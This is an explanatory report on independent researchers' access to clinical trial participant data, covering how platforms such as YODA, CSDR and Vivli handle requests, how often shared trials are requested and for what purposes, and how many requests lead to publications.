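# Independent access to clinical trial data: how much it is used and what it yields

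## What is clinical trial data sharing, and what was it expected to achieve?

Clinical trial data sharing means giving outside researchers access to the records of individual trial participants. A clinical trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and measures what happens to them. The sponsor (the company, agency or institution that runs the trial) holds the records, and until the 2010s outsiders usually saw only what the sponsor and its investigators published. Since about 2013, many drug companies and public funders have let outsiders apply for the records, and thousands of trials are now open to such requests. This experience also bears on whether the law should require AI developers to let outsiders examine their models, and whether enough outsiders would do so, and find enough, to make the requirement worthwhile.

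### What a published paper leaves out

Individual participant data (IPD) are the records of each person in a trial, as opposed to the averages printed in a paper. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual contents as demographic details, medical history, treatments and outcomes. In practice the data are large tables with names and other identifiers removed. An outsider can do little with them without the trial's protocol, its analysis plan and a data dictionary that explains the columns.

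Suppose 2,000 people with high blood pressure take a new pill for three years and another 2,000 take an old one. The paper reports 120 strokes on the new pill (6%) and 160 on the old one (8%). A reader cannot tell from those totals how people over 75 fared, or whether the totals include strokes in people who had stopped taking their pills, but could work out both from the IPD.

Published papers omit much of the data that trials collect. In *The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project*, Ross (2024) describes a federally funded US trial that ran from 1991 to 1995 and collected 230 variables. Its first paper reported a quarter of them, and by 2016 all its papers together had reported 65%. Some omissions are due to lack of space, and others to selective reporting. In older research that Ross cites, 62% of trials had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome (the measure on which a trial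 is meant to be judged), and about half of all trials were never published.

A 2007 US law addressed that problem by requiring sponsors to post summary results in a public registry, generally within a year of a trial's end. This makes it harder to hide a failed trial, but the summaries are still averages, so nobody can run a new analysis on them.

### How a request works

Most company trials sit behind controlled access, which means that a researcher gets the data only after a review of the research proposal and a signed contract. Four services come up again and again in the evidence:

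- **YODA**, the Yale University Open Data Access Project, began in 2011. It has handled requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials since 2014, and the company funds it.
- **ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR)** began in 2013 as GlaxoSmithKline's own site. Roche, Novartis and Boehringer Ingelheim joined the following year.
- **Vivli**, a nonprofit that opened its platform in July 2018, takes trials from companies, universities and foundations. It listed more than 4,600 by late 2019, according to the National Academies' *Reflections on Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2020).
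- **The repository of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI)**, also called BioLINCC, is the public counterpart. It gathers data centrally from trials that the institute sponsors.

A university team that wanted the blood-pressure records through CSDR would submit a question, an analysis plan and a list of its funding and conflicts of interest. Under the platform's *Review of Requests* procedure, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, checks that the form is complete, that the team includes a qualified statistician and that it plans to publish. The proposal then goes to the sponsor, which checks whether the patients' consent covers the research, whether the data can support the analysis and whether the proposal competes with its own publication plans. In exceptional cases, some sponsors may also object because of competitive risk. The company whose drug was tested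 can therefore decline the proposal before any independent reviewer sees it, though CSDR publishes the reason.

A proposal that passes the earlier checks goes to an independent panel, which judges the scientific rationale, the methods, and the team's qualifications and conflicts of interest. The panel can approve it, decline it, or decline it with advice to resubmit, and applicants cannot appeal. CSDR tells applicants to expect a decision in roughly 90 days. YODA runs its own review and the company's at the same time, and finishes the scientific part in about two weeks.

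The next step is the data use agreement, the contract that sets what a researcher may do with the data. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* binds the team to the approved purpose and forbids it to download the data or try to identify anyone. The team must report any safety concern to the sponsor and regulators as soon as it finds one. It must also publish within a year of finishing the analysis, or make the results public another way if no journal accepts the paper. The sponsor may use for free any resulting invention that affects its products, and some sponsors reserve the right to read the manuscript before publication. CSDR's sponsors do not expect to negotiate these terms, and Vivli does not allow negotiation, but universities' lawyers may object. Joseph Ross of Yale told a National Academies workshop that the contract adds more time than any other step at YODA, often three months or more.

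Once everyone has signed, the sponsor anonymises the records, if it has not already, and loads them into a secure workspace, a remote computer where the team can analyse the patient records but normally cannot remove them. CSDR opens the workspace for 12 months and can extend this. Vivli's standard workspace is free for a year and then costs $12 a day, while its most expensive machine costs $280 a day at 2025 prices. The team exports its results, writes its paper and sends the sponsor a copy.

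Open download requires almost none of this. The trial team posts a file that anyone may use for any purpose, so nobody can refuse an unwelcome question, and users don't have to promise not to try to identify patients. Trial units have tended to care more about the second point. *Good practice principles for sharing individual participant data* (Tudur Smith, Hopkins and colleagues, 2015) draws on a survey in which publicly funded UK units supported sharing in principle but preferred controlled access. Some arrangements combine the two approaches. For some studies, Vivli lets approved teams download the files, according to its *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process*.

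### Four uses of the same records

The results that can be credited to data sharing depend largely on how outsiders use the data. The terms for these uses are easy to confuse, but the blood-pressure trial can illustrate all of them.

A **reanalysis** tests the trial's original question again, in this case whether the new pill prevents more strokes than the old one. Suppose the published paper counted only strokes in people still taking their pills. A reanalysis might count every stroke, including those in patients who had stopped, and find 152 on the new pill against 168 on the old. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, so a doctor would have much less reason to switch patients.

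A **reproduction** is a narrower kind of reanalysis that repeats the original methods, including the rule about who counts, to check whether they give 120 and 160 again. A match rules out calculation mistakes and made-up totals, but it doesn't test whether the methods were a good choice.

A **secondary analysis** uses a trial's data to answer a question the trial was not designed to answer, such as whether poor kidney function at the start predicts who will fall. An **IPD meta-analysis** pools patient-level data from several trials. If the blood-pressure trial enrolled only 200 people over 75, its data can support almost no reliable conclusions about that age group, but pooled data from ten such trials may support some.

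Only reanalysis, which includes reproduction, directly checks the sponsor's work. The other uses produce new findings from existing data, so a platform could support many such projects for years without anyone testing a published conclusion.

### What advocates promised and critics feared

A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, made the fullest case for sharing in *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015). The committee expected sharing to help correct errors, the benefit with the most dramatic precedents. Independent researchers had already used trial data to show that some widely used treatments were ineffective or unsafe, and in several cases regulators had restricted a product or its maker had withdrawn it. The committee also expected new findings from data that the original teams had never analysed, and less duplication of trials, which would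 save money and spare future volunteers from risks that earlier trials had already measured.

The moral argument for sharing was that volunteers accept risk for the sake of knowledge, so leaving their data unused wastes part of what they gave. Trial participants seem to agree. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which most were willing to have their data shared and few had strong concerns about the risks.

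Another benefit the committee named is that investigators may take more care when they know others will see their data. This effect is hard to measure. If it is real, some of the value of access comes even when nobody requests the data, and a count of requests or publications will miss it.

The worry about spurious safety findings arises because testing for many possible harms makes a false alarm likely. Suppose a drug has no side effects, and an analyst tests for 20 possible harms, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An analyst who reports only that result can frighten patients off a useful drug. The Institute of Medicine added that such claims could contribute to expensive lawsuits and that the public could remember them even after journals had refuted them.

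Academic investigators feared losing credit for their work. A team may spend years recruiting patients and expect to write a series of papers from the results, but an outsider with early access could publish first. Companies feared that rivals would extract commercial secrets or use the data to win approval for competing products abroad. Privacy concerned everyone, most of all in rare diseases, where a few details can identify a person. Someone also has to pay for cleaning, anonymising and hosting the data, and the Institute of Medicine reported that research institutions feared "unfunded mandates".

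After ten years and several hundred approved requests, Ross reported that YODA had seen no privacy breach, no spurious safety finding that disrupted patient care, and no use of the data for commerce or litigation. He has a stake in this finding because Johnson & Johnson funds the project through a grant to Yale. YODA was also designed to prevent these harms, so its record is much stronger evidence for controlled access than for open download.

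### What the rules require

The Institute of Medicine proposed that investigators share the data behind a published paper within 6 months of publication and the full data set within 18 months of the trial's end, with separate timing for trials that support an application to a regulator. Its committee admitted that no organization had the power to enforce this on everyone.

Medical journals seemed the next best way to get trial data shared, because investigators need to publish in them. In January 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, proposed making sharing a condition of publication. Its *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* would have required authors to share the individual patient data (IPD) underlying their results within 6 months.

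The rule that followed was much weaker. After comments on feasibility, cost and the interests of investigators, the editors said in *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials* (Taichman, Sahni and colleagues, 2017) that the means to require universal sharing did not yet exist. Since July 2018, trial reports have needed only a statement of whether the authors will share their data, and trials that began enrolling in 2019 or later have needed a registered data-sharing plan. In one of the sample statements the paper gives as acceptable, the answer to whether data will be available is "No". ICMJE's current *Clinical Trials* text keeps this arrangement and rejects only the answer "undecided".

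The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has a similar policy. Since January 2023 it has required a data management and sharing plan from every applicant whose research will generate scientific data. In February 2026 it shortened the plan to a form with mostly yes-or-no questions, for applications due from 25 May (NIH, 2026). Applicants may answer that sharing will be limited, but must give specific ethical, legal or technical reasons in at most 300 words. According to NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026), the underlying policy has not changed.

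US law requires summary results, and the main journals and the main public funder require a data-sharing plan. Releasing patient-level data is compulsory only where a particular funder or journal requires it. The Gates Foundation, for example, requires immediate open access to the data behind the research it funds (Clinical Leader, 2025). The drug companies on YODA, CSDR and Vivli take part voluntarily, under terms they helped to write.

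### From willingness to impact

*Status, use and impact of sharing individual participant data from clinical trials*, a 2021 review of 93 studies by Ohmann, Moher and colleagues, divides data sharing into five stages: the intention to share, actual sharing, use of the shared data, research output such as publications, and the impact of that output on research or medical care. Each stage depends on the one before, and the process can stop at any of them, so a promise to share data may never lead to a benefit for patients.

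Investigators say they are willing to share data far more often than they formally commit to it. Ohmann and colleagues found that investigators were very willing to share, though this varied with the purpose. In one survey, 97% would share for a meta-analysis and 73% for a reanalysis. Chen and colleagues found that 10.3% of 313,990 studies on the main US registry up to June 2023 declared a plan to share individual participant data (IPD). More than a third had left the question blank, and excluding those raises the figure to 16%. Even researchers who offer to share their data may not do so. Chen and colleagues describe a test on 1,792 published papers whose authors had offered their data on reasonable request. When asked, 123 (6.9%) supplied usable data.

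Platforms largely close that gap for the trials they list, because the sponsor has committed in advance and a third party handles the request. The later stages are harder to observe. Each platform counts requests and publications differently, and studies of impact are rare. Those studies have mostly relied on proxies such as citation counts, which do not show whether a paper changed what doctors prescribe.

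## How often are shared trials requested, and for what purpose?

By the end of 2015, when the oldest company platform was less than three years old, researchers had requested fewer than one in six of the trials on offer. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues at the Duke Clinical Research Institute reported this in *JAMA* in March 2016. They reviewed every proposal that had led to a signed data use agreement since CSDR, YODA and SOAR (now part of Vivli) opened, and identified each proposal's main aim from its analysis plan.

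Researchers had requested 505 (15.5%) of the 3,255 trials listed across the platforms, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA Indicating Limited Early* (2016). They had requested 24.7% of the phase III trials, the large studies on which drug approvals usually rest, but only about 8% of the other trials. In total, they had submitted 234 proposals.

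Later counts are higher, some far higher. Kochhar, Knoppers and colleagues, who serve on or support the panel that reviews CSDR's proposals, report in *Clinical trial data sharing* (2019) that by January 2019 researchers had requested 1,457 of the more than 4,000 trials CSDR had ever listed. They asked the research community why "the promised demand for data has not been observed". At YODA, researchers had requested 67.8% of the trials by August 2018, according to *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018), and Ross put the share at 89.5% in April 2024. At the NHLBI repository, researchers had requested 88 of the 100 trials by May 2016.

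| Platform and date | Trials listed | Trials with at least one request | Requests | Requests per 100 listed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDR, YODA and SOAR, December 2015 | 3,255 | 505 (15.5%) | 234 | 7 |
| NHLBI repository, May 2016 | 100 | 88 (88%) | 370 investigators | 370 |
| YODA, August 2018 | 270 | 183 (67.8%) | 100 | 37 |
| CSDR, January 2019 | over 4,000 | 1,457 (at most 36%) | 471 | at most 12 |
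| YODA, April 2024 | 459 | about 411 (89.5%) | 385 | 84 |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 8,711 | no comparable figure | 2,233 | 26 |

The 2021 review of 93 studies concluded from platform figures that a large majority of shared data goes unrequested. That holds for CSDR, where at least 64% of the trials had never been requested, but not for YODA or the NHLBI.

Vivli is now much the largest of these services, but the share of its trials that have been used is harder to determine. Vivli (2026) reports 5,566 "studies accessed" as of 1 October. That would be 64% of its listed trials if each were counted once, but the report does not specify whether a trial used by three teams counts once or three times. The total averages about five trials for each of Vivli's 1,099 signed agreements, which is consistent with counting repeats. The 64% is therefore best read as an upper limit, and the true share could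 be much lower.

### Why the shares differ

Some of the spread is due to time, because trials that have been listed longer have had more chances to be requested. At the NHLBI, the median wait for a first request was 235 days. YODA's share rose by more than 20 percentage points in under six years, even though its list grew from 270 trials to 459. But age cannot explain the gap between YODA in 2018 and CSDR in early 2019, because CSDR was the older service.

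The choice of trials probably matters more. *Availability and Use of Shared Data From Cardiometabolic Clinical Trials* (Vaduganathan, Nagarur and colleagues, 2018) examined the 537 heart and metabolic trials on CSDR in May 2017. More than half were early-phase trials, which mostly test safety and dosing in small groups. Researchers had requested 79 trials (15%), including only eight early-phase trials. They had requested a quarter of the phase 3 trials and 61% of the phase 4 trials, which study drugs already on the market.

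YODA's agreement with Johnson & Johnson excludes phase 1 drug trials, so its list has few of the trials that researchers want least. The NHLBI's trials are also unusually large. *Data sharing in clinical trials* (Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues, 2017) puts their combined enrolment at almost 350,000, or about 3,500 people per trial. The heart and metabolic trials on CSDR averaged about 740 people.

YODA's list also grew partly in response to demand. The project first listed recent trials that it expected to interest researchers, and invited them to ask about others. By August 2018 it had received 161 inquiries about 207 trials, and could offer 124 of those trials. A trial added because someone asked about it has a good chance of being requested, although only 31 of the inquiries had led to a request. Ross and colleagues attribute YODA's higher share of trials requested, 68% against 15% elsewhere,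 to preparing data only when someone asks. GlaxoSmithKline, by contrast, listed 2,027 trials on CSDR, an estimated 77% of all the trials it had run. The share of trials requested therefore tends to make a company that lists nearly all its trials look worse than one that lists a popular selection.

Large pooled requests also distort the share. Suppose a platform has 100 trials and ten teams each request a different one, so the share is 10%. If an eleventh team requests 50 of the remaining trials to study how patients respond to placebos, the share rises to 60%, although the platform has gained only one user. If 40 teams had instead all requested the same trial, the share would be 1%, even though the platform would have four times as many users as in the first case.

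One large proposal may account for much of the share of CSDR's heart and metabolic trials that were requested. The 30 proposals for these trials asked for a median of one trial each, but one asked for 45. If all 45 were among the 79 trials requested, the share would have been 6 or 7% without that proposal, instead of 15%. Across all of CSDR, the largest request covered 192 trials from 11 companies, which could be as much as 13% of all the trials requested by January 2019.

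One team applied to YODA for all 123 trials then on its list, to study how well trial participants represent patients in general. That request alone would have raised the share of listed trials requested to 100%, but the team narrowed it after learning that preparing the data would take more than six months. Pooling seems to be more common at YODA than at CSDR. Of YODA's first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data, 45 planned a meta-analysis, while 12 of 174 approved CSDR proposals were IPD meta-analyses. The two counts may not use the same definition, but the gap is wide.

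For these reasons, the number of requests is a better guide to demand than the share of trials requested. YODA looks less impressive by this measure, because its 89.5% share comes from only 385 requests in nearly ten years. Demand is also very uneven. Of the 1,457 CSDR trials with any request, 1,157 (79%) had only one or two, and four had more than ten.

### Growth in requests

Total demand has grown, but not on every platform. CSDR received 70 proposals in 2014, 96 in 2015, 92 in 2016, 85 in 2017 and 97 in 2018. CSDR's *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020) reports 105 for 2019 and presents the rise since 2017 as a sign that the platform was making an impact. Proposals then fell to an average of just under 50 a year, about half the 2019 rate. CSDR had received more than 560 by March 2020, and its *Metrics* (2024) gives a total of 757 by 1 April 2024.

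Some of the decline may reflect requests moving to other platforms. Boehringer Ingelheim, Daiichi Sankyo, Lilly and Takeda shared trials through CSDR in 2017 but had left by mid-2019. Vivli had opened in the meantime, and researchers who wanted trials from a company that had left CSDR had to apply elsewhere.

YODA received about 25 requests a year up to August 2018 and about 50 a year after that. The NHLBI repository drew about 15 new investigators a year in its first twelve years, then 44 a year until May 2016.

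Vivli has grown fastest. It has received 2,233 requests since July 2018, about 270 a year, more than CSDR and YODA together ever received. Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions more than 800 approved proposals, a third more than at the previous annual meeting. The report describes these as approvals from "this year", but Vivli's total for all years was 1,054 in October 2026, so 800 must be a running total. If so, Vivli approved about 200 proposals in the year before the meeting.

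The latest totals for CSDR, YODA and Vivli add up to roughly 3,400 requests since 2013. The number of separate projects is probably smaller, because a team that wants to pool trials from several companies may have to apply to more than one platform.

### Who asks

Most requests come from university researchers in rich countries. Of the 113 projects with signed agreements in the Navar study, 61 (54%) were American, and the rest came from 16 other countries. CSDR's proposals were less concentrated in the United States, which accounted for about 35% of them by January 2019. By March 2020, more than 800 researchers at 500 institutions in 42 countries had contacted CSDR. Kochhar and colleagues nonetheless found very few from low- and middle-income countries.

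Vaduganathan and colleagues identified 26 lead researchers behind the 30 heart and metabolic proposals, four of whom had led more than one. All but one worked in North America or Western Europe, and only one was employed by a drug company. Only 38% specialised in heart disease, hypertension or diabetes, and the others worked in fields such as statistics, epidemiology and public health. So applicants were more often data analysts looking for suitable data than cardiologists with doubts about a particular drug.

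Many of these people have no grant for their project. In the Navar study, 68% of projects had no direct funding, and half of the heart and metabolic proposals named no funding source.

### Downloads from open repositories

Repositories that offer open download report much bigger numbers. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's data-sharing site recorded 5,663 downloads between 2006 and March 2017, by which time it held 51 studies. Nearly three-quarters of the downloads came from the United States. Project Data Sphere, a free library of cancer trials that opened in 2014, held 72 trials when its managers reported that more than 1,400 researchers had used its data more than 6,500 times. The Immune Tolerance Network, which posts a trial's data when the main paper appears, counted more than 1,000 downloads from 20 trials.

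The 5,663 downloads and CSDR's 471 proposals measure different kinds of use, so the ratio between them does not show that open access brings twelve times as much. A download takes a few minutes, while a proposal represents a planned project. The same person can also download a file several times, and Project Data Sphere's figures work out at between four and five visits per researcher. A single proposal can cover dozens of trials, each of which might have meant a separate download. Nobody asks downloaders why they want the data, so the count does not distinguish a class exercise from a serious reanalysis.

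A fairer comparison is with two American cancer screening trials whose access rules fall between open download and full controlled access. The National Cancer Institute shares both through a website. Its staff check that a project is clear and that the data can answer its question, but do not judge its scientific merit. Approved researchers sign an agreement and download the files. Zhu and colleagues report that one trial drew 215 requests in four years and the other drew 240. CSDR received about as many in more than five years, for over 4,000 trials.

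These trials are unusual, however. The first enrolled almost 155,000 people and tested screening for four cancers. The second enrolled almost 55,000 and has a large archive of lung scans, which developers use to build software that detects tumours. That is one reason 22% of its approved projects came from the private sector. About a third of the approved projects on the first trial, and 18% on the second, came from the cancer institute or from centres that had run the screening. Excluding those, each trial still had well over 100 approved projects, so outside demand for a single rich data set can be large.

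Contests have also drawn researchers to shared trial data. When organisers invited teams to find something new in the data from SPRINT, a large blood-pressure trial, they received 143 entries. A Project Data Sphere challenge to predict survival in advanced prostate cancer attracted 549 people in 58 teams. Both contests offered a ready-made task and a deadline, and SPRINT's also paid cash prizes, so they are better evidence of how researchers respond to an invitation than of what they choose to do unprompted.

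### What researchers want the data for

Most requests are for research on new questions. Of the 113 projects in the Navar study, 50 (44%) were planned as secondary analyses of a treatment's effect, such as whether it worked differently in some subgroup. Another 31 (27%) were studies of the disease itself or of characteristics that predict how patients respond. Only five (4.4%) were meant to validate the trial's main result.

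Navar had expected more validation studies and regretted the shortage. "Scientists aren't as interested in repeating someone else's work," she told Proffitt (2016) in *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases*. But she admired the variety of the other studies. Four teams, for example, wanted to study the placebo effect or its opposite, the harm that patients report after taking an inactive pill. No single trial would have been designed for that, but the combined placebo groups of many trials make an excellent data set.

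Other counts are very similar. At the NHLBI, 72% of investigators wanted to explore a new question, 9% were working on statistical methods or trial design, and 7% planned to pool studies. Of the 172 requests with a project description online, only two looked like reanalyses of the main outcome. Between 2014 and 2017, Boehringer Ingelheim approved 37 proposals for its trials on CSDR, and all but one raised new questions. Among the 30 heart and metabolic proposals, the most common subjects were research methods and predicting patients' risk, with six proposals each. One proposed reanalysing a trial of the heart drug carvedilol.

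These four samples are not independent, because several include proposals to CSDR from the same years. Publications show a similar pattern. By the summer of 2019, researchers had published 88 papers from CSDR and YODA data: 49 secondary analyses, 30 meta-analyses, six studies of methods and three reanalyses.

Validation seems to be a more common purpose in YODA's own figures. Of its first 73 proposals, up to June 2017, 17 (23%) named validation among their purposes, and by August 2018 the figure was 24 of 100. Most of the discrepancy probably arises because YODA's form lets applicants choose several purposes, whereas Navar and colleagues assigned each project a single main objective. Those 100 requests listed 187 purposes between them, and a team whose main project is a meta-analysis can add validation as a secondary aim. YODA's category is also broader, covering "validating previous research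 on treatment effectiveness or safety", which need not mean the main result of the requested trial. Only one of the 26 YODA papers published by mid-2019 was a reanalysis, although many of the projects were still under way.

The categories of new research and checking overlap. A meta-analysis that pools every trial of a drug can show that the drug works less well than doctors believed, which corrects the sponsor's account without reanalysing any single trial. Counting only reanalyses therefore understates how much scrutiny the data receive, but it does show how often outsiders set out to test a particular published result, which is rarely. Some companies had feared that outsiders would use CSDR to disprove their trials, but Kochhar and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nothing in the platform's history supported this fear.

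The latest breakdown of purposes published by any platform seems to be YODA's from August 2018, which excludes nearly all the requests Vivli has handled. If reanalyses have stayed between 1% and 4.5% of requests, the roughly 3,400 requests to CSDR, YODA and Vivli would include about 35 to 150 attempts to test a trial's original conclusion. These platforms now list about 12,000 trials.

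## How many requests lead to publications, and what do those publications add?

By spring 2024, 129 of the 757 proposals that researchers had sent to CSDR had led to a publication. That is a publication yield of 17%, but the yield can also be calculated as 34% or 68%, depending on which proposals are counted. YODA and Vivli release less detail than CSDR, and Vivli's figures look better partly because it counts more kinds of output.

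### From proposal to paper at CSDR

CSDR reports that it had received 757 proposals by 1 April 2024. Of these, 593 met the requirements, and the independent panel approved 484. Teams signed contracts for 384 projects, and 374 received data.

| Stage | Projects that reached it | Share of those projects that had published |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal submitted | 757 | 17% |
| Met requirements | 593 | 22% |
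| Approved by the panel | 484 | 27% |
| Contract signed | 384 | 34% |
| Data provided | 374 | 34% |
| Outcome settled | 189 | 68% |

A platform's funders can use the 17% figure to estimate how much published research to expect per proposal submitted. The figure is low mainly because many proposals never led to data access. By April 2024, 339 (45%) had failed or dropped out before that stage, and another 44 were still pending.

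The 34% figure is more useful to a sponsor, which has to prepare records for every project that reaches that stage. It underestimates the share of teams that will eventually publish, because 162 of the 374 teams still had access to their data and many had not had time to publish.

68% is the best figure for how often a project that receives data leads to a paper. It covers only projects whose outcome is known: 129 had led to a paper, 17 had been withdrawn, 19 had researchers who had stopped answering CSDR, and 24 had produced nothing 18 months after their access closed.

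Even the 68% is probably a little high. A successful project is counted as soon as its paper appears, but one with no reported outcome is counted as overdue only after 18 months, so most of the recent projects in the calculation are successes. CSDR also lists 13 teams that withdrew while they had access to the data. If none of them is among the 17 withdrawals already counted, the yield falls to 64%. A further 47 teams had told CSDR to expect a publication. The yield would be 75% if all of them published and 55% if none did.

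The publication figures cover 236 projects, including the 47 expected papers, which is more than the 199 projects for which CSDR had closed access. This is most likely because some teams published, or announced a paper, while their workspace was still open.

If the other 185 teams with data eventually published at the 68% rate, CSDR would have about 255 published projects, only a third of the proposals it had received. Better follow-up of these teams can raise the yield only a limited amount, because nearly half of all proposals end before anyone analyses the data.

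A publication rate of about two-thirds is respectable for research that often has no grant funding, given that about half of all clinical trials are never published. The comparison is loose, since trials can fail in ways that an analysis of existing data cannot, but it suggests that independent researchers who get the data are at least as likely to report their results as the people who run trials.

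Ross told Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025) that many early YODA users treated the data as an "extra" project and often did not finish the analysis. YODA responded by stressing that researchers must report their results and by asking teams each year whether they were still working on their projects.

Other projects may have produced useful answers without publishing them. Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data*, note that researchers often face doubts about whether confirming a known result is enough for a paper. Exactly reproducing a trial's result is useful but may be hard to publish, so publication counts probably miss confirmations more often than contradictions. Nobody seems to have measured how many confirmations go unpublished.

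### How YODA and Vivli compare

YODA and Vivli report the number of publications, but not the number of projects that produced them. These numbers can differ widely. If ten teams get data and one writes six papers while the others write none, the platform has 60 publications per 100 projects, but only 10% of its projects have published. At CSDR, the 129 projects that had published produced 132 publications, so the distinction hardly matters there.

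| Platform and date | Requests | Approved | Publications | Publications per 100 requests | Publications per 100 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDR, April 2024 | 757 | 484 | 132 | 17 | 27 |
| YODA, April 2024 | 385 | 368 | 119 | 31 | 32 |
| YODA, January 2025 | not reported | 431 | 157 | not known | 36 |
| Vivli, October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 | 29 | 61 |

In April 2024 YODA had almost twice as many publications per request as CSDR but only slightly more per approval, so most of the gap arises before approval. Ross reports that YODA had approved 96% of its requests and rejected two. CSDR's panel had rejected 91 proposals or told the applicants to resubmit, and many others had ended before reaching the panel.

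Vivli lists far more publications per 100 approvals than either, at 61, but it counts conference abstracts and university theses as publications and lists each one separately. One project on lupus accounts for three entries in its 2026 list: two conference abstracts and a journal article. Another project contributed an article and a doctoral dissertation.

By April 2024, YODA's users had published 119 papers and presented 89 abstracts. Counting both gives 57 outputs per 100 approvals, close to Vivli's 61, so there is little reason to think that Vivli's users are much more productive than YODA's.

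The share of Vivli projects that have published is unknown. Vivli reports 1,099 signed agreements. If every publication came from a different project, the share would be 59%. If the projects that published averaged two publications each, it would be 29%.

Vivli's counts are also inconsistent. It lists 1,054 requests as approved, 281 as denied, 865 as withdrawn, 228 as in progress and 104 as awaiting revisions. These add up to 2,532, 299 more than the 2,233 requests it has received. Some requests must appear under two headings, such as those that researchers withdrew after approval. Vivli also has 45 more signed agreements than approved requests, although an agreement is supposed to follow an approval. Some requests may have needed separate agreements with different parties, but Vivli does not explain the difference. The totals are good enough for rough comparisons, but not for a stage-by-stage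 account like CSDR's.

YODA's totals have a smaller inconsistency. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) gives 433 approved proposals and 154 publications around November 2024, while the figures for 1 January 2025 are 431 and 157. The total number of approvals should not fall over time, but a difference of two is too small to matter here.

### The delay between access and publication

Few of a new platform's projects will have led to publications, because papers take years to produce. Suppose a platform approves 100 projects a year, and 60% of them lead to a paper three years after approval. After three years, the platform has approved 300 projects and has no papers. After five years, it has 120 papers from 500 projects, a yield of 24%. After ten years, the yield is 42%, even though the researchers are no more productive than before. The yield never quite reaches 60%, because the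 newest projects are always unfinished.

Three years is a reasonable guess for the time from requesting trial data to publishing results, counting the waits for approval and a contract and the time CSDR allows for analysis and publication.

Vivli's history fits this pattern. In *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use of clinical trial data*, Anthony, Pellen and colleagues (2021) searched for journal articles published by the end of 2019 that used data from CSDR, YODA or Vivli. They found none from Vivli, which had opened only 18 months before. A later count, made when Vivli listed about 5,400 studies, found that four of 84 approved requests (4.8%) had led to journal articles. Vivli now lists 646 publications, so neither count was a good guide to what the platform would eventually produce.

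The older platforms' yields were also lower in that later count. Journal articles had come from 61 of 313 approved requests at CSDR (19.5%) and 27 of 159 at YODA (17%). By spring 2024, CSDR's share had risen to 34%, measured among projects with a signed contract.

Vivli's many recent projects still hold down its yield. The growth Vivli reported in 2025 implies about 600 approvals by the autumn of 2024, so roughly 450 of the 1,054 approvals by October 2026 were less than two years old. By contrast, GSK, which founded CSDR, has sent all new requests to Vivli since 2023, according to CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details*. With fewer new projects to dilute the total, CSDR's yield should keep rising for a while, even if its users work no faster than before.

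The NHLBI repository has had longer than any of these services to accumulate papers. By May 2016, researchers had published 277 articles using 47 of the 88 trials that investigators had requested. That is 75 articles for every 100 investigators who had requested data, the highest ratio on record, though one investigator can write several articles. The delay before publication affects this ratio too, because more than half of the investigators had applied since the start of 2012.

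### Who writes the later papers

Original investigators keep publishing from their trials for years, so the number of outside papers means little without the number of papers by the investigators themselves. The best-known comparison concerns the Digitalis Investigation Group trial, in which Ross counted 230 variables. The trial tested digoxin, an old heart drug, in people with heart failure.

*Merits of Data Sharing* (Angraal, Ross and colleagues, 2017) found that nobody published anything further from the trial between 1997, when its main paper appeared, and 2002. The NHLBI released the data between 2000 and 2002. By the end of 2016, researchers had published 75 more studies. People outside the trial team wrote 41 of them (55%).

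The timing suggests that releasing the data revived work on a trial that its own team had left alone. But the team also wrote 34 papers after 2002, which it could have done without the release. Perhaps the prospect of competition spurred the team on, or interest in the drug had returned for other reasons. Advocates of data sharing tell this story because it is striking, so it is a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary trial.

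Outsiders play a smaller role in broader samples. In *Clinical trial data sharing: a cross-sectional study of outcomes*, Rowhani-Farid, Grewal and colleagues (2023) compared 77 studies funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) with 77 similar studies funded by the National Cancer Institute (NCI), all completed between 2010 and 2013. The NHLBI required large studies to deposit their data in its central repository, while the NCI left sharing to the research groups that held the data. Twenty of the NHLBI studies had shared data, compared with four of the NCI studies.

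The 20 heart studies that shared data had produced 188 further papers by their own investigators and 53 by outsiders. The four cancer studies had produced 65 papers by their own investigators and two by outsiders. Depositing data centrally seems to help outsiders publish, although the institutes differ in other ways and four studies are too few for a firm comparison.

All 53 outside papers came from six of the 20 heart studies, and 23 of them used data from one trial, TOPCAT. The trial tested the drug spironolactone in a common form of heart failure and did not show a benefit on its main outcome. Its investigators deposited the data two years after publishing that result. The trial's own team had written 14 further papers, fewer than the outside researchers.

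Rowhani-Farid and colleagues classify 15 of the 23 outside papers as reanalyses of the main outcome. Many of these analyzed that outcome alongside additional variables, in effect to see which patients fared better or worse. That is usually secondary analysis rather than a new test of whether the drug works, so the 15 papers do not contradict the finding that few people request data to check a trial's conclusion.

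The largest comparison covers Johnson & Johnson's trials on YODA. In *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues (2025) examined the 294 trials listed on YODA at the end of 2021 that had a published main result. They searched the papers citing each main result for later studies that used the patient-level data. By December 2024 there were 1,699 such studies, about three-quarters of which pooled data from more than one trial, but a quarter of the 294 trials had none.

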